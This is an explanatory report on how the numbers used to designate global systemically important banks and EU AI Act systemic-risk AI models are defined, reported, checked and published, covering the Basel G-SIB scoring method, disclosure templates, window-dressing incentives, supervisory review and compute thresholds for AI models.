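# Reporting and Publishing the Numbers Used to Designate Systemic Banks and Systemic-Risk AI Models

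## What designation is and why it depends on reported numbers

Designation is an official decision that a bank or an AI model is important or risky enough to carry extra obligations. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the financial authorities of the large economies coordinate their policies, named the first global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). G-SIBs must hold extra capital because their failure could damage the world financial system. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 created a comparable status for the most capable AI models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Their developers have duties that other developers do not.

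Both kinds of designation depend largely on indicators, which are measured quantities such as a bank's total exposures or the amount of computation used to train a model. Regulators get most of these figures from the firms they are deciding about, which usually have something to lose from a high number.

### Why regulators single out some banks

When a very large bank fails, much of the damage falls on others who had no say in how it was run, such as banks that lent to it, companies that relied on it to make payments, and taxpayers who may have to fund a rescue. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors that wrote the G-SIB method, argues in the rule chapter *Global systemically important banks* that a bank pursuing its own profit does not count the harm its failure would do to others, so it may rationally take more risk than is good for the system. The Committee adds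 that if investors expect a government to step in, they have less reason to watch the bank closely and the bank has more reason to take risks, a problem economists call moral hazard.

The Committee chose to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. A cautious, well-run bank therefore scores as high as a reckless one with the same business. This choice makes reporting easier, because the indicators are amounts of activity that a bank can add up from its books, and nobody has to estimate the probability of failure.

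A designated bank faces higher capital buffers, rules on total loss-absorbing capacity (capital and debt that can take losses if the bank fails), requirements on how authorities could wind it down, and stricter expectations from supervisors (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The capital buffer matters most here because its size depends directly on the bank's score. Capital is mainly shareholders' money and retained profit, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything, and banks tend to regard it as expensive.

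### The G-SIB method in outline

Every year supervisors collect data from a sample of banks that includes the 75 largest in the world, any bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and others that national supervisors choose to add. The Committee uses these data to calculate a score for each bank in basis points (hundredths of one per cent). The score is roughly the bank's average share of the sample's total activity, so a bank with an average share of 3% would score 300.

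Thirteen indicators feed the score. They fall into five categories, and each category counts for 20%.

| Category | Indicators and their weight in the score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims outside the home country; liabilities outside the home country (10% each) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held against other financial institutions; liabilities to them; securities the bank has issued (6.67% each) |
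| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients; payments (6.67% each); underwriting of debt and shares; trading volume (3.33% each) |
| Complexity | Face value of derivatives traded outside exchanges; assets with no observable market price, known as Level 3 assets; securities held for trading or available for sale (6.67% each) |

The Committee prefers this spread to a method with only a few indicators, which it considers less robust. The spread also limits how much any single figure affects the total score. If a bank that scores 300 on every indicator cuts its Level 3 assets by a tenth, its total score drops by about two points.

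Two points can still matter a good deal, because the consequences come in steps. A bank with a score of 130 or more is a G-SIB. Above that line lie "buckets" 100 points wide, each with its own capital requirement, which the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page gives as a percentage of the bank's assets after weighting them for risk:

| Bucket | Score in basis points | Extra capital |
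|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

Supervisors can override the calculated result by moving a bank up or down, or by adding one that scored below 130. The Committee expects them to do so rarely, and only with well-documented evidence.

The FSB's latest list, published on 25 November 2026, has the same 29 banks as the 2025 list. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), counted 16 in bucket 1, seven in bucket 2, five in bucket 3, only JPMorgan Chase in bucket 4 and none in bucket 5. Only two banks changed buckets. Walker (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that the French bank BNP Paribas rose to bucket 3, which raises its surcharge to 2%, and the Japanese group MUFG fell to bucket 1, which lowers its surcharge to 1%. The FSB attributed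 the moves mainly to changes in the banks' business, with the complexity indicators shifting scores the most.

These decisions rely on figures from an earlier period. The FSB used figures from the end of 2024 for its November 2025 list, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list* (2025).

### Why a bank would want a lower number

A bank has the strongest temptation to lower its score when it expects to land just above a threshold. For a bank with €700 billion of risk-weighted assets, an extra capital requirement of half a percentage point comes to €3.5 billion. A bank that expects to score 231 can avoid that requirement by losing two points, while a bank at 280 gains nothing from losing the same two.

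The Committee intended some of this pressure. It uses rising surcharges to discourage banks from becoming more systemically important. A bank that responds by permanently selling part of its derivatives business has done what the Committee hoped for. But a bank can get the same relief by shrinking that business for a few weeks around the measurement date and then rebuilding it. Both banks report the same figure and receive the same score, though the second is as dangerous as before for most of the year.

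Supervisors think some banks temporarily reduce their apparent footprint around reporting dates, a practice they call window-dressing. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed changes to counter it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024). The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments on 16 October 2026, together with a consultation on the whole G-SIB method.

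Firms also have reason to want less reporting because it takes work. In its 2024 proposal, the Basel Committee saw benefits in applying the new rules to every bank in the exercise, but asked whether covering a narrower group would be enough, to reduce the burden. The same trade-off affects which banks report at all. At present, banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish their indicators even if they are too small for the main sample. Raising the threshold to €350 billion could spare 24 banks from reporting, as Walker (2026) reported in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*.

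### The European rule for AI models

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many different kinds of task. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, explains in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* that it counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs, and the total number used in training is the model's training compute. Every developer of such a model must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer whose model has systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

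A model can acquire systemic-risk status in two ways under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for a general-purpose model. The second is by designation, if the Commission finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel.

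The European Commission's text of *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. Because the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only once it is on the market, the recital uses compute as one workable approximation to start from. It says the threshold should change with the technology and be supplemented by benchmarks. The Commission can make both changes, and it describes the 10^25 threshold as under review.

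For designation by decision, the Commission must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. In plain words they are:

- the number of parameters, the internal values that a developer adjusts during training;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens (words or pieces of words);
- training compute, either in FLOP or inferred from estimates of what the training cost, how long it took or how much energy it used, in the wording that SpringLex reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024);
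- the modalities, meaning the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or sound;
- evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or how it behaves, including how far it can act on its own and which tools it can use;
- the number of business users;
- the number of end users.

The list includes user numbers because the drafters considered a model's reach as well as its ability. A model may pose a systemic risk simply because so many people and companies rely on it.

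Several of these criteria could serve as indicators in the banking sense, but the annex gives no weights or formula for combining them. The Commission makes an overall assessment instead. A bank can estimate its own score in advance because the Basel Committee publishes the cut-off, the bucket thresholds and the totals by which it divides each bank's figures. A developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has no comparable way to work out whether the Commission will designate the model.

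The compute threshold gives developers the same kind of incentive that the buckets give banks, but with one large step instead of several small ones. A developer that counts 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, while one that counts 0.9 × 10^25 doesn't have to. The Commission can still designate a model with a low count under Annex XIII, and it can act if it learns of a model that the developer should have notified it about. To use either power, the Commission has to find out about the model, which is hard if the developer holds most of the relevant figures.

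### One fixed line, or a place among competitors

A bank's score depends on its share of the sample total. In the Basel Committee's series, total exposures across the sample grew from about €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, so a bank whose own exposures grew by 69% over those eleven years ended with the same size score it began with. If one bank corrects a number, the total changes, and so does every other bank's score. Supervisors therefore need all the banks in the sample to count the same things in the same way, in the same year.

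The Commission can apply the compute threshold by comparing one developer's count with 10^25, without knowing what anyone else reported. The EU was therefore under less pressure to create a common yearly return for AI developers. Developers mostly report that they have crossed the threshold, whereas banks report many comparable quantities every year.

### Four steps: defining, collecting, checking, publishing

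Whoever runs a reporting system, for banks or for AI models, has to define each figure, collect it, check it and publish it. The system can go wrong at any of these steps.

Defining a figure means specifying what counts toward it, so that two firms with identical activity report the same number. This takes detailed instructions, and the Basel Committee's for the end-2025 exercise run to 59 pages. For AI models, Recital 111 partly defines compute by including the operations used for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as for the main training run. The term "number of end users" leaves open whether to count people, accounts or visits, and over what period.

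To collect a figure, a regulator must also know who should report it. This is fairly easy with banks, because size determines who reports and a large bank's accounts show its size. But an AI developer is normally the first to know that it has passed 10^25 FLOP, and for a while it may be the only one that knows.

Checking means comparing a reported figure with other evidence. Bank supervisors review the data from June to August each year, before the scores become final. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, starts from the developer's notification, which must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The developer therefore supplies both the figure and the first evidence for it.

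The Basel Committee publishes the indicator values of every bank in the main sample, so anyone can check the scores by recomputing them. *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. A model's name on the list shows that it has this status but does not reveal its compute, users or test results.

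Doing one step carefully does not correct a fault in another. For example, when a figure is defined as the value on a single day, a window-dressed figure can mislead even if it follows the instructions exactly, arrives on time, agrees with the bank's books and appears in full on a public website.

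## The bank template and what banks publish from it

The template that large banks fill in every year is an Excel workbook with one worksheet for data. The rules for each cell are in the Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026). Suppose a bank has €25 billion of Level 3 assets, which have no observable market price. The bank takes this figure from its accounts, enters it in one cell and sends the workbook to its national supervisor, which forwards the data to the Committee. The bank also publishes the figure on its own website, and the Committee publishes it on its website later in the year.

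### Who reports, and for which date

The Committee scores only the banks in its main sample. It divides each bank's figures by the sample totals, which it calls denominators. More banks must publish their figures than receive a score. The duty to publish covers every bank with a leverage exposure above €200 billion, and any smaller bank that was a G-SIB the year before. Leverage exposure is a broad measure of size that adds derivatives, lending secured on securities and part of the bank's undrawn credit lines to the ordinary assets on its balance sheet. For this exercise, banks must also include their insurance subsidiaries.

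Banks above €200 billion that fall outside the main sample form an "additional sample". At the end of 2024 it included KBC of Belgium, the Japanese investment bank Nomura, the British building society Nationwide and American Express. The Basel Committee does not score these banks or include them in the denominators, so their published figures do not affect any bank's score.

Parts of the exercise are voluntary in some jurisdictions. If a bank does not supply a value, its supervisor has to estimate one from public information, so the bank still receives a score.

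Most figures describe the bank's position on the last day of its financial year. For the end-2025 exercise, that day fell between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026, in most cases on 31 December. Payments, underwriting and trading volume are totals for the 12 months up to that day. Banks can window-dress their position on a single day, so they also report averages and month-end values for many indicators. These did not count towards the end-2025 scores.

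A bank also needs to know which companies in its group to count. Large banking groups often own insurers, and the Basel Committee counts them in full for six indicators, including total exposures and Level 3 assets. For the other seven, such as payments and custody, an insurer counts only to the extent that the capital rules already treat it as part of the banking group. When a bank adds an insurer's balance sheet to its own, it must remove dealings between the two. In the Committee's example, a bank with assets of €40 owns an insurer with assets of €20. The bank's assets include a €3 shareholding in the insurer and a €1 loan to it, and the insurer's include €3 of dealings with the bank. Removing this €7 from the combined €60 leaves €53.

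### What a bank can enter in a cell

Banks must fill in the worksheet's yellow cells. They may use the green cells for comments and for figures supplied on a best-efforts basis. Supervisors fill in the red cells. Banks may not alter the sheet or copy its cells into a new workbook, because the Committee might then be unable to validate the data or combine them with other banks' returns.

Every data line has a permanent code. Level 3 assets, for example, are item 12.a in the current worksheet, and their code is GSIB1229. Lines move as the Committee adds and removes items (it removed 13 for the end-2025 exercise), but an analyst can use the code to follow one series through many years of templates.

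A column headed "Checks" displays a message when an entry breaks a rule. Most mandatory cells accept only positive values, so a minus sign produces "No negatives please". Typing "n/a" produces "No text please". Some checks compare two cells. For example, a bank reports the shares it holds in other financial institutions and, separately, the short positions that offset them. The worksheet displays an error if the short positions are larger than the holdings.

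An empty cell could mean that the bank has none of the asset, doesn't know the amount, or forgot to fill it in. The Basel Committee allows a bank to enter zero only if the group's activity is truly zero, and the bank must then choose "Confirmed zero" from a menu beside the cell. The worksheet prompts for confirmation if the bank enters an unconfirmed zero, and shows an error message if it confirms a zero but enters another number. These checks help prevent false zeros, which would make the bank's score too low and, by shrinking the sample total, make other banks' scores slightly too high.

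Banks can use estimates where they lack exact data, but they must mark the cell "Estimated value" and briefly explain the method in a comment. Supervisors can then see which figures come directly from the accounts and which are estimates.

The worksheet adds the lines together to produce the 13 indicators, but it calculates an indicator only when all the cells it depends on are free of errors. One missing entry for derivatives can therefore prevent the worksheet from calculating total exposures. Banks also have space to explain any large change since the previous year.

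These checks are good at catching entries in the wrong form, but they may miss a wrong number in the right form, such as 52 where the accounts show 25. The Committee therefore expects every bank to have its own internal process for checking each item before it submits the workbook.

### How the Committee defines Level 3 assets

The definition starts from international accounting rules, which sort assets carried at fair value into three levels by how the bank arrives at the price. For Level 1 assets, such as shares listed on a large exchange, the bank uses quoted prices for identical assets in an active market. For Level 2 assets, it uses other observable market data, such as the published interest rates used to value a simple swap. For Level 3 assets, it must rely significantly on its own assumptions, as it might for a stake in a private company.

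The Basel Committee limits item 12.a to assets that the bank carries on its balance sheet at fair value and prices on a recurring basis. This excludes a large group of assets that are just as hard to price. Banks hold many ordinary loans at cost and estimate their fair value only in the notes to the accounts. Those loans do not count as Level 3 assets for the G-SIB score, even if the estimate depends entirely on the bank's own assumptions.

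Banks must report Level 3 assets gross, including those held by the group's insurers but excluding positions between companies in the same group. If a bank's national accounting standard has no equivalent of Level 3, the bank follows the international definition, which the Committee reprints in an appendix.

Assets are hardest to classify at the border between Level 2 and Level 3, because a bank often values an asset using both observable and unobservable inputs. The whole asset takes the level of the least observable input that is significant to the valuation. Suppose a bank values a 30-year derivative using published interest rates and its own estimate of how much those rates will fluctuate after year 20. If the estimate significantly affects the price, the entire derivative is a Level 3 asset. Otherwise, it is a Level 2 asset and isn't counted in the indicator.

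The accounting standard sets no percentage for "significant" and leaves it to judgement, so two careful accountants could put the same derivative in different categories and both could defend the result. The Committee's definition is about as tight as it can be, given that it has to rely on accounting judgement here. It settles most questions about what to include, and a supervisor can use it to see exactly where to look when two similar banks report very different figures.

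### Payments, a figure that banks have to build

A bank already needs its Level 3 figure for its accounts. The payments indicator takes more work, because a bank has no accounting reason to know how much money it sent in a year. It has to assemble the number from its payment systems, and the Committee's rules mostly deal with ways a bank could count a payment twice or miss it.

The indicator covers only outgoing payments that the bank made, for itself or for customers, through large-value payment systems (the networks banks use to send each other big sums) or through another bank acting as agent. It excludes payments that travel only through retail systems and payments between companies in the same group. If two banks owe each other money and settle only the difference, each must generally still report the full amount it owed. The bank reports 12 lines, which it converts into its reporting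 currency either with the year's average exchange rates or day by day.

Some banks can't separate internal payments from external ones. The Basel Committee lets them report a figure they know is too high, as long as they disclose this in a comment. An overestimate slightly lowers the scores of the other banks in the sample because it raises the denominator, though it looks safe to a supervisor because the bank reporting it gains nothing.

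### From the cell to the score

The Committee divides a bank's value by the sample total and multiplies by 10,000 to get basis points. At the end of 2024 the banks in the main sample held €756 billion of Level 3 assets between them. The bank with €25 billion therefore gets

25 ÷ 756 × 10,000 ≈ 331 basis points

on this indicator. Level 3 assets are one of three indicators in the complexity category, and complexity is one of five categories. Dividing 331 by three and then by five gives about 22, which is what the €25 billion contributes to the final score.

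Now suppose another bank in the sample finds €10 billion of Level 3 assets it had left out. The total rises to €766 billion. The first bank still has €25 billion, but its indicator score falls from 331 to about 326, and its final score falls by about 0.3 points. Every other bank that holds Level 3 assets also loses points, in proportion to its holdings.

A change of 0.3 is usually too small to matter, but it can affect whether a bank is designated because the Committee rounds each final score to the nearest whole point before applying the cut-off of 130. If the first bank's unrounded score was 129.6, it rounded up to 130 and the bank was a G-SIB. The other bank's correction lowers that score to 129.3, which rounds down to 129. Unless supervisors step in, the first bank leaves the list and no longer faces the 1% capital surcharge, even though its own business and reporting have not changed.

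The sample totals differ widely, so an error of the same euro amount changes a bank's score far more for some indicators than for others. The table shows roughly how much a bank adds to its final score by reporting an extra €10 billion on an indicator. It uses the Basel Committee's end-2024 totals and ignores the small increase in the total that the extra amount would cause.

| Indicator | Sample total (€ billion) | Points added by €10 billion |
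|---|---|---|
| Level 3 assets | 756 | 8.8 |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | 4,445 | 1.5 |
| Claims outside the home country | 26,525 | 0.4 |
| Total exposures | 112,282 | 0.2 |
| Derivatives traded outside exchanges | 715,872 | 0.01 |
| Payments | 3,448,906 | 0.002 |

Ten billion euros of Level 3 assets adds about 50 times as much to the score as ten billion euros of total exposures, even though total exposures have three times the weight. The vague border between Level 2 and Level 3 therefore matters, because a bank that moves a few billion euros of assets across it can gain or lose several points. Errors of the same percentage have much more similar effects across indicators. Overstating €25 billion of Level 3 assets by 1% adds about 0.2 points, as does overstating €100 trillion of payments by 1%.

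The denominators also change over time. The sample total for Level 3 assets was €387 billion at the end of 2017, so a bank that held €25 billion then scored about 646 on the indicator. The same holding scored 331 at the end of 2024. Part of the drop comes from a change of definition, since the Committee has included insurance subsidiaries from the end-2021 data onward. The rest comes from changes in other banks' holdings and in which banks are in the sample.

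The Basel Committee caps the substitutability score, which covers payments, custody, underwriting and trading, at 500 points. Its worked example is an imaginary bank that holds a fifth of all assets in custody and would score 868 in this category without the cap. The cap lowers the bank's final score from 356 to 283 and moves it from bucket 3 to bucket 2. A moderate mistake in such a bank's custody figure would not change its own score, because the category would stay at 500, but it would change the denominator used to score the other banks.

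### What the bank publishes

The public version of the return is much shorter than the workbook. Banks publish it in Template GSIB1 under Pillar 3, the part of the Basel rules on public disclosure. The Basel Committee's *Macroprudential supervisory measures* contains the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. That version has a row for each of the 13 indicators and one column of values. The row for trading volume has two parts, one for bonds and similar instruments and one for shares and other securities, because the Committee scores them separately and averages the scores. The €25 billion of Level 3 assets goes in row 12.

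When the FSB named the first G-SIBs in 2011, outsiders did not have the full set of figures needed to recompute the result. The Committee added a requirement to publish when it revised its method in July 2013. The template's stated purpose is to give readers details of the indicators used in a G-SIB assessment. Publication also lets banks compare their figures with those of their competitors and see how far they are from the next bucket.

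A bank must publish within four months of the end of its financial year, or by the end of April if the year ends in December. A bank that has crossed the €200 billion threshold for the first time has until July. The published values must match those the bank sent to its supervisor. If the bank later changes a published figure, it also needs to send its supervisor a revised workbook. For the end-2025 exercise, the deadline for that was 31 July 2026.

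The Basel Committee also requires banks to say where their public figures are. In the workbook, each bank gives the date, language and exact web address of its disclosure. The bank's homepage is not enough, and if the figures are inside a longer report, the bank must give the page number. Without these details, anyone comparing a hundred banks would have to search a hundred websites.

Under the rules for Template GSIB1, the bank should accompany its figures with the date they refer to, the date it first published them and a link to the previous year's disclosure. It may also explain mergers, its bucket, changes in its capital requirement and any estimates it used.

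A bank must flag every estimated value in the workbook and describe the method, but the Basel Committee lets the bank decide whether to publish that explanation. A supervisor can therefore see that a figure is an estimate, while a reader of the bank's website may have no way to tell. Publishing the explanation would take little extra work, since the bank has already written it.

Template GSIB1 is also less detailed than the workbook. This makes no difference for Level 3 assets, because that indicator is a single cell. But total exposures combine 15 cells, several of which count only in part. For instance, a bank counts only 10% of the credit lines it can cancel at any time, so €100 billion of such lines adds €10 billion. Someone who sees only the total can't check whether the bank applied the right percentages. National authorities may require their banks to publish the full breakdown, and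 any bank may choose to. The Basel Committee asks banks that publish it to link to it from their Pillar 3 report.

### What the Committee publishes and what it keeps confidential

The Committee receives banks' data only through national supervisors, who forward the workbooks to its Secretariat. The Secretariat treats the raw data as confidential and shares them, including the banks' names, with a small working group. The 13 indicator values are not confidential because the banks publish them.

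On 27 November 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) released the denominators and each bank's indicators with that year's G-SIB list. The cut-off score and bucket thresholds are also public, so anyone can repeat the calculation for any bank in the main sample, from the €25 billion to the final score. The results may not match the official ones exactly, because a bank can correct a figure during the summer review after publishing the original.

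Scores contain much more information than the G-SIB list, which gives only each bank's bucket. The 2026 list puts the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China in bucket 3, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). In that bucket, a bank scoring 332 and a bank scoring 427 have the same capital surcharge, but the first is close to moving down a bucket and the second is close to moving up, and investors need the scores to tell them apart.

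The timing limits how useful the data are to the banks. A bank publishes its own figures in April, but in 2025 the Committee released the matching denominators in late November. Until then the bank has to estimate its score with older denominators. For the end of 2024 it would have divided its €25 billion by the end-2023 denominator of €727 billion and arrived at 344 on the indicator instead of 331. This changes the final score by less than one point. But if all the denominators rise in the same year, the differences add up, and a bank close to a threshold can't be sure of its bucket.

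The Committee keeps several kinds of information from the banks' workbooks confidential. These include the separate lines behind each indicator, the month-end values that supervisors use to study window-dressing, and the flags and comments that banks add to individual cells. They also include "ancillary" figures, such as total revenue and the number of countries in which the bank operates, which supervisors may consider when they decide whether to override a calculated score. The Committee's promise of confidentiality covers only its own handling of the data. It doesn't stop banks or national authorities from publishing more, and in the United States and the European Union they do.

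### The American and European forms

Large banks in the United States report their indicators on the FR Y-15, the Federal Reserve's Systemic Risk Report. They file it every quarter, within 50 days of the quarter's end, or 65 days for the December quarter. The form covers American banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets and foreign banks with at least that much in the United States. Many of these banks are far too small to become G-SIBs, but the Federal Reserve also uses the form to monitor risk and to decide which rules apply to large banks that are not on the global list.

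The form has separate schedules for the Committee's five categories and for short-term wholesale funding, money that a bank borrows for short periods from professional investors, who may withdraw it quickly in a crisis. The Federal Reserve needs this figure because it calculates each American G-SIB's surcharge in two ways and applies the higher result. The first follows the Committee's method. The second replaces the substitutability category with short-term wholesale funding and multiplies each indicator by a fixed number instead of dividing it by the current sample total, so another bank's error does not affect a bank's score. However, the fixed numbers go out of date as the banking system grows. The rules may soon change. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve is preparing to finalise a new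 surcharge framework.

The Federal Reserve publishes most of each bank's FR Y-15 return online, including many lines that the Committee treats as confidential raw data. It withholds items that come from other, confidential returns, along with totals that would reveal them. Banks can ask it to keep other items confidential if they give reasons.

The European Union has turned the Committee's template into law. This uniform format had its own regulation until 2021, when the EU moved it into its general standards for Pillar 3 disclosure. Once a year, banks use it to publish the indicators and the lines they calculated them from. They don't have to publish the ancillary figures or the memorandum items, which include the month-end values. The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks, extends the disclosure to banks with exposures above €200 billion and publishes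 the results in one place.

| Form | How often | Who reports | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel workbook and Template GSIB1 | Yearly | Banks with exposures above €200 billion, and the previous year's G-SIBs | The 13 indicators |
| FR Y-15 | Quarterly | US groups, and foreign banks' US operations, with at least $100 billion in assets | Most individual lines |
| EU uniform format | Yearly | EU G-SIBs and other EU banks with exposures above €200 billion | The 13 indicators and the lines behind them |

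A reader can therefore check a French bank's total exposures by adding up the lines and applying the percentages. If a bank's country requires only Template GSIB1, the reader has to accept the total. The American form also publicly shows the bank at four different dates, which neither of the yearly forms does.

Experience in the United States and Europe weakens the argument that detailed figures have to stay secret. Some of the world's largest banks have published individual lines for years while competing with banks that publish only totals. If this had seriously harmed them, they would probably have pressed much harder for the American and European rules to match the Committee's minimum, though that doesn't prove publication is harmless.

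### The proposal to raise the threshold

The Basel Committee's October 2026 consultation could reduce the number of banks that publish. The higher threshold of €350 billion, which could spare 24 banks, would cut the additional reporting pool by 60%, according to Walker. A 60% cut of 24 banks implies that the pool would shrink from about 40 banks to about 16.

There is a reasonable case for the change because the €200 billion threshold has stayed fixed while banks have grown. If it had risen in line with the main sample's total exposures since the end of 2013, it would have reached about €339 billion by the end of 2024. A €350 billion threshold would therefore be roughly as high, relative to the size of the banking system, as the original was at the start. The Federal Reserve has a similar problem with its fixed-dollar thresholds and is considering a way to adjust them every five years, EconoTimes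 reported.

The effect on designation would probably be small. Banks in the additional sample don't count towards the denominators, so no score would change if they stopped publishing. Most of them also score far below the cut-off of 130. Using the end-2024 total, a bank with exposures of €350 billion would score about 31 on size and would need to average about 155 in the other four categories to reach 130 overall. Its share of those activities would have to be about five times its share of total exposures.

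A specialised bank can be systemically important without being very large. State Street, an American bank that mainly holds assets in custody for investors, is a G-SIB although it is much smaller than most of the others on the list. The previous year's G-SIBs have to publish whatever their size, so a bank like State Street would still have to publish under the new threshold. But if a bank growing into such a role was not yet on the list and had exposures below €350 billion, outsiders might lose the yearly figures that would have let them notice it first. Supervisors could still ask it for data and add it to the sample.

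## How bank figures are checked, corrected and manipulated

Suppose a bank holds €52 billion of Level 3 assets and someone in its reporting team types 25 instead of 52. The template's built-in checks would miss the mistake, and if nobody noticed it, the bank's final score would be about 23 points too low. The bank would probably find an overstatement quickly, since that would raise its capital requirement.

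### The bank's own controls

Subsidiaries in many countries send their figures to head office, where a reporting team adds them up, removes dealings within the group and compares the result with the accounts and with last year's return. The team would be unlikely to miss a fall from 52 to 25, but could easily miss a fall from 52 to 49 caused by one subsidiary putting a portfolio in Level 2 by mistake. The bank's internal auditors test the process from time to time, but they don't recalculate every figure.

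The Basel Pillar 3 rules require a bank to review these disclosures as carefully as it reviews the management commentary in its annual report. A senior officer must also attest in writing that the bank followed the control process its board agreed to. In the United States, the chief financial officer signs the FR Y-15. Signing makes one person accountable and gives them a reason to ask questions, but nobody that senior can personally check a payments total that staff have assembled from dozens of systems.

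The Basel Committee expects the indicator totals and their components in the workbook to be "of the highest quality", but banks may supply the memorandum items on a best-efforts basis if necessary. Those items include the month-end values, so some of the evidence on window-dressing comes from figures that banks may have prepared less carefully.

Many large banks still struggle to add up their own data. During the 2008 crisis, some could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose if a particular counterparty failed, because separate systems recorded the same customer in different ways. In January 2013 the Basel Committee published 14 principles for collecting and reporting risk data, known to bankers by their document number, BCBS 239. Eleven apply to banks and three to supervisors. The first G-SIBs were supposed to comply by January 2016. In its progress report of November 2023, nearly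 eight years after that deadline, the Committee found that only two of the 31 banks it assessed complied fully with every principle. There was no principle that all 31 had fully put into practice.

The 29 banks in that result may still publish correct indicators, because BCBS 239 covers risk data in general and asks for speed and flexibility as well as accuracy. A bank with poor systems can produce a correct figure once a year if its staff spend enough weeks reconciling spreadsheets by hand. Producing the same figure every day is much harder, and supervisors who want to measure banks more often have to take that into account.

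### Which figures the external auditors cover

External auditors give an opinion on a bank's financial statements. The Basel rules don't require an auditor's opinion on the G-SIB return itself, though a national supervisor can ask for one. The audit therefore gives more protection to indicators that closely match figures in the accounts.

| Indicator | Nearest figure in the audited accounts |
|---|---|
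| Level 3 assets | The total in the note on fair values, usually very close |
| Total exposures | The balance-sheet total, before the additions for derivatives and undrawn credit lines |
| Derivatives traded outside exchanges | Face values, where the notes give them, sometimes mixed with exchange-traded contracts |
| Assets in custody | None, because the assets belong to clients |
| Payments | None |

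If the error were in the accounts too, an auditor who tests the Level 3 note would have a good chance of finding the missing €27 billion. If the accounts showed €52 billion and only the template showed €25 billion, anyone could find the error by comparing the two. Payments, underwriting and trading volumes have no direct counterpart in the accounts, so the whole substitutability category, a fifth of the score, depends on figures that no auditor has examined for another purpose.

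### What supervisors can see

Banks supply the data and national authorities validate them, according to the Basel Committee's publication of the 2025 results. A supervisor can compare a return with the bank's previous one, its other returns and those of similar banks. It can also send in examiners or make the bank pay for an outside review. British supervisors used such reviews to examine how banks produced their regulatory returns, and wrote to chief executives in September 2021 that some firms prepared the returns with less care than their financial statements.

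Supervisors can check a bank's figures by comparison only where a second source exists. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to change the American surcharge, describes the FR Y-15 data as "often unavailable from other sources". That is a good reason to collect the data, but it also means that mistakes in them can go uncorrected. Where there is no other source, the supervisor has to check whether the bank's process for producing the figures is sound.

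Most of the large penalties in this field are for unsound processes:

| Bank | Authority and date | Penalty | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup's UK operations | Prudential Regulation Authority, November 2019 | £43.9 million | Weak controls over regulatory returns, which were often inaccurate, between 2014 and 2018 |
| Citibank | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, October 2020 | $400 million | Deficiencies in risk management, data governance and internal controls |
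| Standard Chartered | Prudential Regulation Authority, December 2021 | £46.55 million | Five errors in a measure of dollar liquidity, weak controls, and a lack of openness with the regulator |
| Citigroup and Citibank | Federal Reserve and Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, July 2024 | $135.6 million | Too little progress on the problems found in 2020, including data quality |

The Prudential Regulation Authority supervises banks in Britain, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks in the United States. The British authority had asked Standard Chartered for the liquidity figure because it was worried about the bank's access to dollars, so each error made that access harder to monitor. The bank also spent four months investigating one of the errors internally before reporting it.

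None of these cases involved a G-SIB indicator, but they give some idea of what poor data can cost a bank. For the bank in the opening section with €700 billion of risk-weighted assets, one bucket was worth €3.5 billion of capital. Assuming a euro of equity costs the bank five cents a year more than the debt it replaces, avoiding that requirement saves €175 million a year. The two British fines together come to about half of one year's saving. A bank that knowingly filed a false return would face far worse than a fine of this size, possibly including criminal charges against its staff. But if a bank's errors were merely careless and lowered its requirement, such fines alone would not make accurate reporting the cheaper choice.

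### The summer review and restatement

In the data-quality review from June to August, reviewers can compare every bank's entry for the same line. A supervisor with two large banks may not notice that one of them has read an instruction differently from everyone else, but a reviewer with 75 returns is more likely to.

Most banks have already published their indicators by July, so a correction that month leaves a wrong figure on the bank's website. If the review changes a number, the Basel Committee requires the bank to publish the accurate one in the financial quarter after the scores become final. The scores become final in August, so a bank whose financial year is the calendar year has to correct its disclosure between October and December.

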